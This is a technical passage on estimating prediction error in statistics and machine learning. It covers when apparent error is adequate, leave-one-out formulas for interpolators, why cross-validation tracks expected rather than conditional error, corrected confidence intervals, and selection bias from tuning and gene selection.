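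When the model is right, resampling can be substantially more accurate than the apparent error. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) starts from data on 200 transplant patients, 138 of whom developed anemia. It treats a fitted logistic regression with 17 coefficients as the truth and simulates 100 new sets of outcomes. Error is measured by the total deviance over the 200 patients, which averaged about 214. The RMSE was 54.2 for the apparent error, 48.8 for cross-validation with 20 folds, 40.7 for the .632 estimator and 34.8 for a covariance penalty from the parametric bootstrap. With about 12 patients per coefficient, the RMSE of cross-validation was only 10% lower than that of the apparent error. The covariance penalty had the advantage of simulating from a model of the correct form. It also showed that the fit used about 23 degrees of freedom, so AIC, which counts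 only the 17 coefficients, would have corrected too little.

The ranking is similar for flexible regression methods. In *Estimators of extra-sample error for non-parametric methods*, Borra and Di Ciaccio (2008) compared error estimators in simulations with regression trees, neural networks and projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth functions of combinations of inputs. The parametric bootstrap and repeated ten-fold cross-validation with Burman's bias correction estimated prediction error best.

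### The case for reusing the training data

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024) prove in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* that, for a wide range of models in large samples, $K$-fold cross-validation with a fixed number of folds does no better than the uncorrected apparent error.

Their argument compares the sources of the two biases. As the sample grows, a learner's predictions approach a limit, and the distance from it has a systematic part and a random part. The systematic part shrinks at rate $n^{-\gamma_b}$ and the random part at rate $n^{-\gamma_v}$, so the smaller exponent, $\gamma$, sets the overall rate. The apparent error is too low because each outcome influences its own prediction. This influence depends only on the random part, so the bias is of order $n^{-2\gamma_v}$. The $K$-fold cross-validation estimate is too high because its models are trained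 on less data. This affects both parts, so the bias is of order $n^{-2\gamma}$, which cannot be of smaller order than the apparent error's bias because $\gamma \le \gamma_v$. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, both biases are of order $1/n$ and soon become negligible.

In nearest-neighbor regression, the apparent error can have little optimism even when five-fold cross-validation overstates the error. With $k$ neighbors, the in-sample optimism is $2\sigma^2/k$. With 10,000 observations and 500 neighbors, this is $0.004\sigma^2$, well below the sampling standard deviation of about $0.014\sigma^2$. But averaging over 500 neighbors smooths away real differences between cases, and more data would bring those neighbors closer. The learning curve is therefore still falling, and five-fold cross-validation, which trains on fewer observations, overstates the error. With only 10 neighbors,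 the optimism is $0.2\sigma^2$, 14 times the standard deviation, so the apparent error is too optimistic to use.

Iyengar and colleagues judge the methods by their 90% intervals, which are the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors computed from the spread of the losses. In large samples, an interval around the apparent error contains the conditional error 90% of the time only if $\gamma_v$ exceeds 1/4. $K$-fold cross-validation requires $\gamma$ to exceed 1/4, which is at least as strict, and leave-one-out needs neither condition. Above 1/4, the bias shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. In the regression example, exceeding 1/4 corresponds to having far fewer inputs than the square root of the sample size.

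The theorems assume that the number of inputs stays fixed as the sample grows. They also require a smooth or piecewise linear loss, which excludes misclassification error, and a learner whose predictions at new points barely change when one observation is deleted.

Their simulations mostly used 10 inputs and 500 repetitions. The table gives the percentage of nominal 90% intervals that contained the conditional error.

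| Learner | Observations | Apparent error | Five-fold | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1,200 | 77% | 55% | 78% |
| Ridge regression | 4,800 | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Nearest neighbors, about 900 | 9,600 | 88% | 61% | 88% |
| Random forest on small subsamples | 9,600 | 85% | 42% | 90% |
| Nearest neighbors, about 30 (portfolio choice) | 9,600 | 0% | 66% | 89% |

With 19,200 observations, increasing the number of folds from five to twenty raised the forest's coverage from 34% to 45%, still well below the 86% for the apparent error. The ordering was the same in a test on a data set of a million records. With 40,000 training observations and many neighbors, the intervals covered the true error in 90% of repetitions for the apparent error, 81% for five-fold cross-validation and 76% for two-fold.

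The learners for which the apparent error does well here are unusually smooth. Each tree in the forest saw only about 39 of the 9,600 observations, whereas most analysts grow deep trees on bootstrap samples of full size. The simulated noise had a standard deviation of 1, yet the intervals for the mean squared error of the forest and the nearest-neighbor rule were hundreds of units wide, so almost all of their error came from oversmoothing. These conditions make optimism negligible and the learning curve steep. The simulations therefore support the theorem but provide little evidence about learners that follow their data closely.

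When the interval around a $K$-fold estimate misses the true error, the estimate is too high, and Iyengar and colleagues accept that an analyst facing high stakes may prefer that kind of mistake. Their theorems cover only plain $K$-fold, which does not correct for training each model on less data. In a simulation with the forest, they also tried a version by Bates and colleagues that adds a bias correction and wider intervals. With five folds, it did better than plain cross-validation, but its coverage still fell from 81% with 10,000 observations to 47% with 300,000. The apparent error had 88% coverage at the larger size. Iyengar and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to choosing between models, because the apparent error always picks a ridge penalty of zero and the largest of a set of nested models.

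The argument for using the apparent error no longer holds when the number of inputs grows with the sample size. For ridge regression with 1,800 observations and 1,200 inputs, the apparent error was too low by 2.81 and five-fold cross-validation was too high by 5.75, and neither method's intervals ever contained the true error. Leave-one-out cross-validation was off by 0.01 on average, but its intervals contained the true error only 58% of the time.

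### Models that fit their data perfectly

An interpolator violates the conditions of Iyengar and colleagues because each outcome determines its own prediction, however large the sample. Its apparent error is 0 whether it predicts new outcomes well or badly. The leave-one-out shortcut and generalized cross-validation also appear to fail, because every residual is 0 and every leverage is 1, so both formulas give $0/0$.

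A small ridge penalty resolves this. Let $K=XX^\top$, the $n\times n$ matrix of inner products between the training inputs, and suppose that it has an inverse, which normally requires at least as many inputs as observations. With penalty $\lambda$, the residuals are $\lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, and one minus the leverage of case $i$ is $\lambda$ times the $i$th diagonal entry of $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The factor $\lambda$ cancels from the ratio, so letting the penalty go to zero gives

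$$y_i-\hat y_i^{(-i)}=\frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

This formula gives the exact held-out residual of the minimum-norm interpolator. Generalized cross-validation replaces the denominator with the average diagonal entry. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) likewise notes that an equally elegant formula exists where the ordinary one fails.

For example, suppose two observations have inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and outcomes 3 and 0. Then $K$ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, $K^{-1}y$ is (2, −1), and both diagonal entries of $K^{-1}$ are 2/3, so the held-out residuals are 2/(2/3) = 3 and −1/(2/3) = −1.5. Refitting gives the same residuals. Without the first observation, the model predicts 0 for an outcome of 3, and without the second it predicts 1.5 for an outcome of 0. The leave-one-out estimate, the mean of the squared held-out residuals, is 5.625, and the apparent error is 0.

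In a larger problem, the resampling estimates are close to the true error on average. Suppose there are 100 observations, 200 independent normal inputs whose total effect has variance 1, and noise of variance 1. The smallest-norm interpolator has an expected error of 2.51. Leave-one-out averages 2.495. By a large-sample calculation, generalized cross-validation averages about 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.75. Although this estimate is noisy, its RMSE is less than a third of the apparent error's RMSE of 2.51. Five-fold cross-validation averages 2.27, which is too low because here a model fitted to 80 observations predicts better than one fitted to 100.

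*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* analyzes generalized cross-validation for ridge regression in large samples and relates ordinary leave-one-out to it. *Overparameterized random feature regression with nearly orthogonal data* (2022) proves that both estimates vary little for random-feature models with many more features than observations, whatever the penalty, including zero. According to *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*, a penalty chosen by cross-validation or its generalized form is also nearly the best for estimating the coefficients and for the in-sample error.

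All of these formulas need predictions that are weighted sums of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs, and a penalty that can shrink to zero. The one-nearest-neighbor rule has no such penalty, but leaving out a case only requires finding its nearest neighbor among the other cases. For a fully grown decision tree or a neural network that has learned its training labels, the analyst has to refit the model without some of the data or score it on cases that were not used to fit it.

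## Which model's error does cross-validation estimate, and how uncertain is the figure?

Ten-fold cross-validation fits and scores ten models, but the analyst usually discards all ten and deploys an eleventh, fitted to all the data. The cross-validation estimate could describe the error of that eleventh model (its conditional error) or the average error of the models that the learner would produce from samples of this size (the expected error). For least squares, Bates and colleagues proved that it estimates the expected error and is almost unrelated to how the deployed model's error differs from that average. The standard error that analysts usually report with the estimate is also too small, sometimes by a large margin.

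### Independence from the fitted model's error

In the toy problem, the rule predicts 5 for the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. Its conditional error is 13, and leave-one-out gives 8.89. If every number had been 3 higher, the rule would predict 8 and its conditional error would be $12+(8-6)^2=16$. Leave-one-out would still give 8.89, because it depends only on the differences between the numbers. Those differences carry no information about how far the sample average lies from the population average, and the conditional error grows with that distance.

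Regression works the same way. Adding $x_i^\top\kappa$ to every outcome, for any vector $\kappa$, raises the least-squares coefficients by $\kappa$ in the full fit and in the fit for every fold, so no held-out residual changes. Bates and colleagues call an estimate with this property linearly invariant. Setting $\kappa=-\hat\theta$ turns the outcomes into the residuals of the full fit, so the cross-validation estimate can be calculated from those residuals and the inputs alone.

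The conditional error, $1+\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert^2$ in the regression example, depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients $\hat\theta$. If the linear model is true and the noise is normal with constant variance, the residuals and the fitted coefficients are projections of the same noise onto perpendicular spaces, which makes them independent for given inputs. Therefore

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}\;\perp\;\mathrm{Err}_T\;\mid\;X.$$

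Suppose two labs run the same experiment at the same inputs, and each fits a model to its own outcomes. The second lab's cross-validation estimate is exactly as informative about the prediction error of the first lab's model as the first lab's own estimate is.

### How much the difference matters

The estimate and the conditional error can still be related through the inputs, since an unlucky set of input values may raise both, but this link is weak. In the regression example, with 100 observations and 20 inputs, the conditional error has a mean of 1.253 and a standard deviation of 0.091, and only about 1.3% of its variance comes from the input values. The correlation between the conditional error and any linearly invariant estimate therefore cannot exceed 0.11. In a simulation of this example, Bates and colleagues found a correlation below 0.01 for cross-validation.

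Because the covariance is so close to zero, the mean squared distance from the conditional error is roughly the sum of the squared bias, the variance of the estimate and the variance of the conditional error. For generalized cross-validation in the example, these are 0.00001, 0.0391 and 0.0082. The RMSE is 0.198 against the expected error and 0.218, about 10% higher, against the conditional error, which is the error of the model in hand.

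The choice of target matters more when there are more inputs per observation. When the number of inputs $p$ and the number of observations $n$ are both large, the variance of the conditional error is about $p/n$ times that of the cross-validation estimate. With 10,000 observations and 20 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.0006 for the conditional error and 0.014 for the estimate, so the choice of target hardly matters. With 2,000 inputs instead, the standard deviations are 0.009 and 0.020.

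Changing the estimator does not help. Bates and colleagues show that Mallows's $C_p$, the leave-one-out bootstrap and the .632 estimator are all linearly invariant for least squares. The estimate from a single hold-out is also linearly invariant if the analyst then refits the model to all the data.

The theorem does not cover other learners or least squares with the wrong model, so the evidence for those cases comes from simulation. For logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a correlation that was small but larger than for least squares, and cross-validation was again slightly closer to the expected error. For ridge regression, the correlation was small under light shrinkage and about 0.15 under heavy shrinkage. They suggest that when a model overfits less, the held-out data are more like new data. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* notes that the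 two targets are practically the same for learners whose error approaches its limit faster than $1/\sqrt n$, but can differ substantially for flexible learners such as random forests with many features.

### The usual standard error

Let $e_1,\dots,e_n$ be the held-out losses and $\bar e$ their average, which is the cross-validation estimate. Most analysts calculate its standard error as if the losses came from $n$ separate experiments:

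$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n(e_i-\bar e)^2}.$$

A 90% interval is $\bar e\pm1.645\,\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}$. But the losses are not independent, and the formula for $\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}$ leaves out their covariances within and between folds, which are usually positive.

A large-sample calculation gives the size of the mistake for leave-one-out with least squares and normal inputs. Let $\gamma=p/n$ and let the noise variance be 1. The held-out residuals are normal with variance $1/(1-\gamma)$, so their squares have variance $2/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the usual formula gives $2/[n(1-\gamma)^2]$ for the variance of the estimate. The true variance is $2/[n(1-\gamma)^3]$, larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the target is the conditional error, its own variance also counts, and the factor becomes $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. The table gives the resulting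 miss rates for nominal 90% intervals.

| Inputs per 100 observations | Variance factor, expected error | Intervals that miss it | Variance factor, conditional error | Intervals that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 11% | 1.11 | 12% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 12% | 1.22 | 14% |
| 20 | 1.25 | 14% | 1.50 | 18% |
| 50 | 2.00 | 24% | 3.00 | 34% |

The simulations by Bates and colleagues, which used ten folds, are consistent with this. With ten observations per input, the intervals missed about 15% of the time. With 20 inputs, coverage was poor until the sample reached 400 observations. The number of folds made little difference.

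Their most striking example has 90 observations and 1,000 independent inputs, of which four affect a yes-or-no outcome. The best possible rule errs on 20% of new cases. In 1,000 simulated data sets, using logistic regression with a lasso penalty fixed in advance, the 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time. The true variance of the estimate was about 2.65 times what the formula gave, so the intervals would have to be $\sqrt{2.65}\approx1.6$ times as wide. One likely reason is that the lasso has to find four inputs among 1,000, and the same few influential observations affect which inputs it selects in most of the folds.

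### Why one run is not enough

Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator based on a single run of $K$-fold cross-validation, including one that estimates the missing covariances from the losses, is unbiased for the variance under every distribution. Their proof uses only $v$, $c_{\mathrm w}$ and $c_{\mathrm b}$ from the variance formula, and the mean loss $\mu$.

To learn about the covariances, an analyst can average the squares $e_i^2$, the products of two losses from the same fold, and the products of two losses from different folds. These averages have expectations $v+\mu^2$, $c_{\mathrm w}+\mu^2$ and $c_{\mathrm b}+\mu^2$. The weights on $v$, $c_{\mathrm w}$ and $c_{\mathrm b}$ in the variance formula add up to 1, so combining the averages with these weights gives, in expectation, the variance plus $\mu^2$. Cancelling $\mu^2$ would require weights that add up to 0, so no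 weighted combination of the averages has the variance as its expectation. If the losses in one run are all high, the analyst cannot tell whether the learner is poor or whether the losses tend to rise and fall together and happened to rise this time.

Valid intervals are still possible despite the theorem. An analyst can repeat the whole procedure on parts or resamples of the data, or assume that the learner is stable enough for the covariances not to matter.

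### Intervals that assume a stable learner

*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) gives an interval for a different target, the average conditional error of the $K$ models fitted in that particular run. If an influential observation makes all these models worse, the estimate and the target rise together, so the effect cancels out of the difference between them. The remaining difference comes mostly from variation in the cases used for scoring, which the spread of the losses measures.

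Their proof needs a form of stability. When one training observation is replaced, the loss on a new case changes. The mean square of this change, after subtracting the change in average loss over all cases, must shrink faster than $1/n$. With a fixed number of folds, a weaker condition is enough. The difference between the estimate and its target is then approximately normal, and the simplest of their variance estimates is $(n-1)/n$ times the square of the usual standard error. The usual interval is therefore correct in large samples for the average error of the fold models, but it may be too narrow for the expected error or the deployed model's error. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) also covers the expected value of the fold models' average error.

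Least squares violates the condition when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the sample size. Replacing one observation then changes a typical prediction by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. The square of this change is of order $1/n$, which does not shrink fast enough. In the regression example, Bates and colleagues found a correlation of 0.085 between the cross-validation estimate and the average error of the fold models, so the estimate tracks even this target weakly.

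Bayle and colleagues also tried an interval for ridge regression that relies on a worst-case inequality instead of a normal approximation. Its narrowest version was 91 times as wide as the widest of their own intervals. Their own method can also compare two learners, by applying the same formula to the difference between the learners' losses on each case.

The correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003 is for repeated random splits. Suppose an analyst makes $J$ splits with $n_1$ observations for fitting and $n_2$ for scoring, and the $J$ estimates have sample variance $S^2$. If the splits were independent, the variance of their average would be $S^2/J$. The corrected figure is

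$$\Big(\frac1J+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\Big)S^2.$$

With 100 splits of 90% and 10%, the multiplier rises from 0.01 to 0.121, so the standard error is about 3.5 times as large. The extra term comes from assuming that the estimates from any two splits have a correlation of $n_2/n$. This is correct if the training data have no effect on the rule, because the splits are then related only through shared test cases, but it is a guess for other learners. Bates and colleagues object that corrections of this type use only the sample size and the spread of the errors, and so cannot detect the covariance that makes the usual standard error fail.

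### Intervals that repeat the whole procedure

Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, estimate the standard error of a cross-validation result by bootstrapping. They draw bootstrap samples from the data and run several cross-validation splits within each. Copies of the same observation must stay on the same side of a split, or the model would be tested on data it was trained on. The results vary between bootstrap samples and between splits of the same sample. A random-effects model separates these two sources of variation, and the standard deviation between samples serves as the standard error. The resulting confidence interval is for the expected error at the training size used in the splits.

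The separation saves computing time, because each bootstrap sample needs only a few splits. The best number of splits per sample is roughly constant, so any extra model fits should go to more bootstrap samples. With only 50 to 100 model fits in total, the random error in the estimated variance is too large to ignore, however the fits are divided between bootstrap samples and splits.

Bates and colleagues aim at the conditional error instead. Leave out one fold and let $\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{in}}$ be a cross-validation estimate from the other $K-1$ folds. Fit one model to all of those $K-1$ folds, with conditional error $\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{in}}^{*}$, and let $\bar e_{\mathrm{out}}$ be its average loss on the fold left out. Then

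$$\mathbb{E}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{in}}-\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{in}}^{*}\big)^2=\mathbb{E}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{in}}-\bar e_{\mathrm{out}}\big)^2-\mathbb{E}\big(\bar e_{\mathrm{out}}-\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{in}}^{*}\big)^2.$$

The left side is the mean squared distance between a cross-validation estimate and the error of the model it is supposed to describe, which is the quantity needed to build an interval. The analyst can estimate the first term on the right from the gap between the cross-validation estimate and the fresh fold's average loss, and the second from the spread of the losses in that fold. If the squared gaps average 0.010 and the fresh fold's average has a sampling variance of 0.007, the mean squared error is 0.003 and the standard error is about 0.055. The identity holds because the fresh fold is independent of the data in the other folds.

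This calculation is for a sample with one fold removed, so Bates and colleagues multiply the result by $(K-1)/K$. They also keep the standard error between 1 and $\sqrt K$ times the usual one, and correct the center of the interval for the smaller training sets. They chose the conditional error as the target because the identity applies to it, and they know of no similar identity for the expected error.

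They call the method nested cross-validation, which is also the name of an older procedure for evaluating a tuned model. For example, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the older procedure in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* to choose among prediction pipelines and then score the chosen one.

Nested cross-validation takes much more computation than ordinary cross-validation. Each partition into $K$ folds needs $K$ fits that leave out one fold and $K(K-1)/2$ that leave out two. Bates and colleagues needed about 200 random partitions for a stable standard error, which for ten folds comes to 11,000 fits instead of 10. The whole procedure took about 10 seconds for a sparse logistic regression on 90 observations, but it would take about 15 months for a model that takes an hour to fit, if the fits ran one at a time.

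For some learners the cost nearly disappears. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, calculate the whole interval from one fit, for ridge regression, smoothing splines and similar methods under squared error. They use a block version of the leave-one-out shortcut. If $H_{kk}$ is the part of the matrix $H$ that belongs to fold $k$, the held-out residuals of that fold are

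$$(I-H_{kk})^{-1}(y_k-\hat y_k).$$

The same formula with a larger block handles two folds left out together. Cao and Stringer want to use the interval to choose the penalty, which would otherwise require thousands of repeated fits for every candidate value.

An earlier method by Austern and Zhou targets the expected error by running leave-one-out many times on data sets of half the original size. Bates and colleagues tried it on least squares with 20 inputs. At 200 observations, its intervals were twice as wide as those from their own method, which already had correct coverage. The extra width became acceptable only at about 800 observations.

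| Method | Target | Extra model fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayle and colleagues | Average error of the $K$ fold models | None | Needs a stable learner |
| Nadeau and Bengio | Expected error at the splits' training size | None | Assumes a fixed correlation between splits |
| Cai and colleagues | Expected error at the splits' training size | Often hundreds or more | Unreliable with few fits |
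| Bates and colleagues | Conditional error of the full model | About 11,000 for ten folds | Computing time |

### How often the intervals miss

Bates and colleagues compared their interval with the usual one in simulations and on real data. For the real data, they drew small samples from a large data set and used the remaining cases to measure the true error. All the intervals are meant to miss the conditional error 10% of the time.

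| Problem | Observations | Usual interval misses | Nested interval misses | Nested width ÷ usual width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 20 inputs | 100 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 1,000 inputs | 90 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 1,000 inputs | 200 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Lasso, 500 inputs | 100 | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates of US communities, 99 inputs | 50 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
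| Crime rates of US communities, 99 inputs | 100 | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |
| Corn or oats from radar images, 174 inputs | 50 | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |

The 28% for the problem with 90 observations is slightly below the earlier 31%. These intervals include a standard transformation for error rates, and the best possible error is slightly different. The nested interval's miss rate is much closer to 10% throughout, but it is still too high in the smallest samples. A single 80/20 hold-out followed by a refit did worse on the crime data. With 50 communities, its intervals were 1.8 times as wide as the usual ones and missed 34% of the time.

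All of these problems have few observations per input, where the table for least squares also predicts trouble. The broadest comparison is *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error*, which tests 13 methods on 19 regression and classification problems with seven learners and eight loss functions. Earlier studies covered much less. Nadeau and Bengio used three data settings with two learners each, and Bayle and colleagues used two data sets and no bootstrap methods. In the large benchmark, the interval of Bayle and colleagues performed very well and needs no extra computation, although its official target is neither the conditional nor the expected error. So the narrowness of the usual interval is a problem mainly where the sample is small for the learner. Bates and colleagues likewise expect that interval to do better with more observations per input and with more shrinkage.

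### Estimating the error of one particular model

An analyst who deploys the model trained on part of the data, instead of refitting on all of it, can use the held-out part to estimate that specific model's error. The independence theorem no longer applies, but the estimate is noisy if the test set is small.

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, reduce the noise by borrowing from other splits. They split the data once to train the model they will recommend, and then make about 40 more random splits of the same sizes. They assume that the true errors of all these models vary around a common mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$. If the test on the held-out data gives an estimate $\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_0$ with variance $\sigma_0^2$, the combined estimate is

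$$\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_0/\sigma_0^2+\hat\mu/\tau^2}{1/\sigma_0^2+1/\tau^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average over all the splits, an ordinary cross-validation estimate. For example, suppose the hold-out gives 1.6 with a variance of 0.04, the average over splits is 1.3, and the models differ with a variance of 0.01. The hold-out then gets a weight of 20%, and the combined estimate is 1.36. Pan and colleagues also give a Bayesian version, which supplies an interval.

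One simulation used the lasso on 150 observations with 50 inputs, four of them useful. When the test part was small, the cross-validation average was closer to a specific model's error than that model's own test result was. When the test part was large and the training part small, the models differed more from one another, and the model's own test result was closer. An estimate combining the two was never worse than the better one.

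Combining the estimates brings a modest gain. Pan and colleagues trained random forests on 80 hours of bicycle rental records, tested them on another 220 hours, and measured the true error on the remaining 17,079. The true mean squared error was 17,665, and the hold-out estimate was off by an average of 2,050, cross-validation by 2,040, and the two combined estimates by 1,925 and 1,940. The 95% intervals covered the true error 93% to 96% of the time for this data set, 89% to 95% in the lasso simulations, and only 85% to 93% for the AUC. The combined estimates also describe a model trained on a subset of the data, so they no longer apply if the analyst refits the model to all of it.

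Park and Lee keep the model fitted to all the data and construct an interval for its own error without any refitting, for logistic regression. Their correction resembles the leave-one-out shortcut. Let $\hat\eta_i$ be patient $i$'s fitted score (the log-odds of the event), $\hat\pi_i$ the corresponding probability, and $y_i$ the outcome, coded 1 for an event. Park and Lee replace the score with

$$\hat\eta_i+\hat\lambda(\hat\pi_i-y_i),$$

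which moves it away from the patient's own outcome, and then calculate the loss. The number $\hat\lambda$ is the same for everyone and solves

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\hat\lambda d_i}{1+\hat\lambda d_i}=\frac pn,\qquad d_i=\hat\pi_i(1-\hat\pi_i).$$

Suppose there is one predictor for every ten patients and all the fitted probabilities are close to 0.5. Then $\hat\lambda$ is 0.44. If a patient with a fitted probability of 0.5 had the event, their adjusted probability is 0.445 and their log loss rises from 0.69 to 0.81.

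The adjusted losses all depend on the same fit and the same $\hat\lambda$, so their spread understates the uncertainty, much as it does in cross-validation. Park and Lee add a variance term for the shared error. In simulations with 1,000 or 2,000 patients and normal predictors, the 95% intervals covered the fitted model's Brier score and log loss in 93.0% to 96.6% of samples. Without the extra term, coverage was as low as 75%.

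This result is consistent with the independence theorem, because an interval can cover the conditional error without tracking it from sample to sample if it is wide enough to allow for that error's variation. In logistic regression, the estimate can also track the conditional error to some extent. Errors in the intercept and in the slope along the true signal change both quantities by the same amount to first order, so they cancel from the difference. This may be why Bates and colleagues found a larger correlation for logistic regression than for least squares.

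A popular bootstrap interval does far worse in this setting. It takes the quantiles of the apparent performance over bootstrap samples and shifts them by the estimated optimism. With 600 or 1,200 patients and one predictor for every ten patients, the 95% intervals covered the true Brier score in 0% to 15% of samples and the true AUC in 0% to 5%. Park and Lee prove that the coverage can fall to zero, because the interval's center is biased and its width shrinks as the sample grows.

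Their method for ordinary logistic regression assumes that the predictors are normally distributed or depart from normality only in certain ways, and heavy-tailed predictors can bias it. They also tested it with 34 predictors derived from hospital records. With 170 patients, 42 of 1,000 samples had no finite fit, and the method's interval contained the true log loss in only 77% of the rest.

For ridge-penalized logistic regression, Park and Lee use a one-step approximation to leave-one-out that allows general predictors and a wrong model. They drew repeated samples of 100 to 1,700 people from the hospital records and from a diabetes data set. Their 95% intervals covered the fitted model's log loss 94.8% to 96.1% of the time, and each interval took less than a thousandth of a second to compute. The usual interval from ten-fold cross-validation had nearly as good coverage. On the diabetes data,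 which have six predictors, it covered the log loss 93.0% of the time with 100 people and 93.8% with 200.

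## What happens when the evaluation data have already been used?

The standard errors and intervals discussed so far apply to one learner that the analyst chose before looking at any scores. In practice, analysts usually score many versions of a model and keep the best. Cross-validation scores each observation with a model fitted without it, but the analyst then uses all the held-out losses to choose a version. The held-out data therefore serve as training data for that choice, and the chosen version's score is partly an apparent error.

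### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose an analyst compares 20 models that all have a true error of 0.30. Each estimate is unbiased and independent of the others, with a standard deviation of 0.03, about what a test set of 230 cases gives. The lowest of 20 independent normal values lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below their mean. The best score therefore averages

$$0.30-1.87\times0.03=0.244.$$

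The analyst would report the lowest of the 20 estimates, an error of about 24%, for a model that errs on 30% of new cases, even though each estimate was unbiased on its own. The size of this selection bias depends on the number of models tried.

| Equally good models tried | Average best score | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.265 | −0.035 |
| 20 | 0.244 | −0.056 |
| 100 | 0.225 | −0.075 |
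| 1,000 | 0.203 | −0.097 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of models but in direct proportion to the noise. With ten times as many test cases, the best of 20 models would average 0.282.

The same argument explains why the apparent error is too low, except that here an analyst chooses among models instead of a learner choosing among rules.

The bias is smaller when the models' scores are correlated, as they tend to be when computed on the same cases, because noise that all the models share doesn't favor any of them. If the 20 estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the best would average 0.275. The bias is also smaller when the models really differ in accuracy. If one of the 20 had a true error of 0.20 and the rest 0.30, the analyst would pick it about 90% of the time, and the winning score would be too low by only about 0.01. Selection bias is therefore largest when the models are about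 equally accurate and the choice among them matters least.

### Choosing the inputs before splitting the data

Around 2000, researchers who built classifiers from gene-expression data usually began by reducing the thousands of genes to a handful. Many used all the tissue samples to choose the genes before cross-validating the classifier. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the resulting bias on two well-known data sets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes and the other with 72 leukemia samples and 7,129 genes.

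One study chose genes one at a time for a linear classifier, Fisher's rule. When every sample was used to choose the genes, leave-one-out cross-validation gave an error of 6.5% for the colon data and 0% for the leukemia data, with only three genes each. When the gene selection was repeated inside each round of ten-fold cross-validation, the errors were about 15% and 5%.

They also shuffled the class labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that no gene could be informative except by chance. A support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between the classes) had an average leave-one-out error close to zero with 128 chosen genes. Choosing the genes again in every round gave an error between 0.40 and 0.45. That is about right for worthless predictions here, since a rule that guesses in proportion to the 40 tumors and 22 normal samples errs 46% of the time.

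The shuffled data looked so good because of chance correlations. With 62 samples, the correlation between a random gene and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the strongest of 2,000 such correlations will usually exceed 0.4 in size. Because the gene is chosen using the full sample, including the cases that cross-validation later holds out, it appears to predict those cases as well.

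Once all the samples have been used to choose genes, splitting them into training and test sets does not make the test sets independent of that choice. In an earlier study of the data that Ambroise and McLachlan examined, the researchers chose genes using all the samples, including those later used for testing. They then averaged the test error over 200 random splits. With three genes and 5% of the samples held out, the average error was 10.7% for the colon data and 0% for the leukemia data.

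### Tuning and nested cross-validation

Tuning a parameter causes the same bias on a smaller scale. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated studies of 40 patients and 6,000 genes, with 20 patients in each class and no real difference between the classes, so the true error was 50%. They tuned two classifiers by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error found for each. This error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, which assigns each patient to the class with the closer average profile after pulling both profiles together, and 41.7% for a support vector machine. In more than a fifth of the simulated studies, the estimate was too low by over 20 percentage points.

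The support vector machine is the more informative case because Varma and Simon repeated the choice of genes in every leave-one-out round. They left only the choice of two tuning parameters outside the loop, and this was enough to lower the estimate by 8 points.

The remedy is to treat tuning as part of the learner and cross-validate the whole procedure. This is the older meaning of nested cross-validation:

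1. Divide the data into outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the remaining data, run an ordinary cross-validation for every candidate setting and pick the setting with the lowest error.
3. Fit a model with that setting to all the remaining data.
4. Score this model on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the losses.
6. To get the model for deployment, carry out steps 2 and 3 on the full data set.

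Different outer folds may pick different settings. The result is an estimate for the procedure "tune, then fit", and it does not belong to any one setting. With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $|\Lambda|$ candidate settings, Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits as

$$K_o\big(K_i|\Lambda|+1\big).$$

Nested cross-validation with ten outer folds, ten inner folds and 20 settings takes 2,010 fits, compared with 201 for tuning once and fitting the final model. Baygin and colleagues note that the extra computation may add little if the analyst fully specifies the model in advance and tests it once on a large untouched set.

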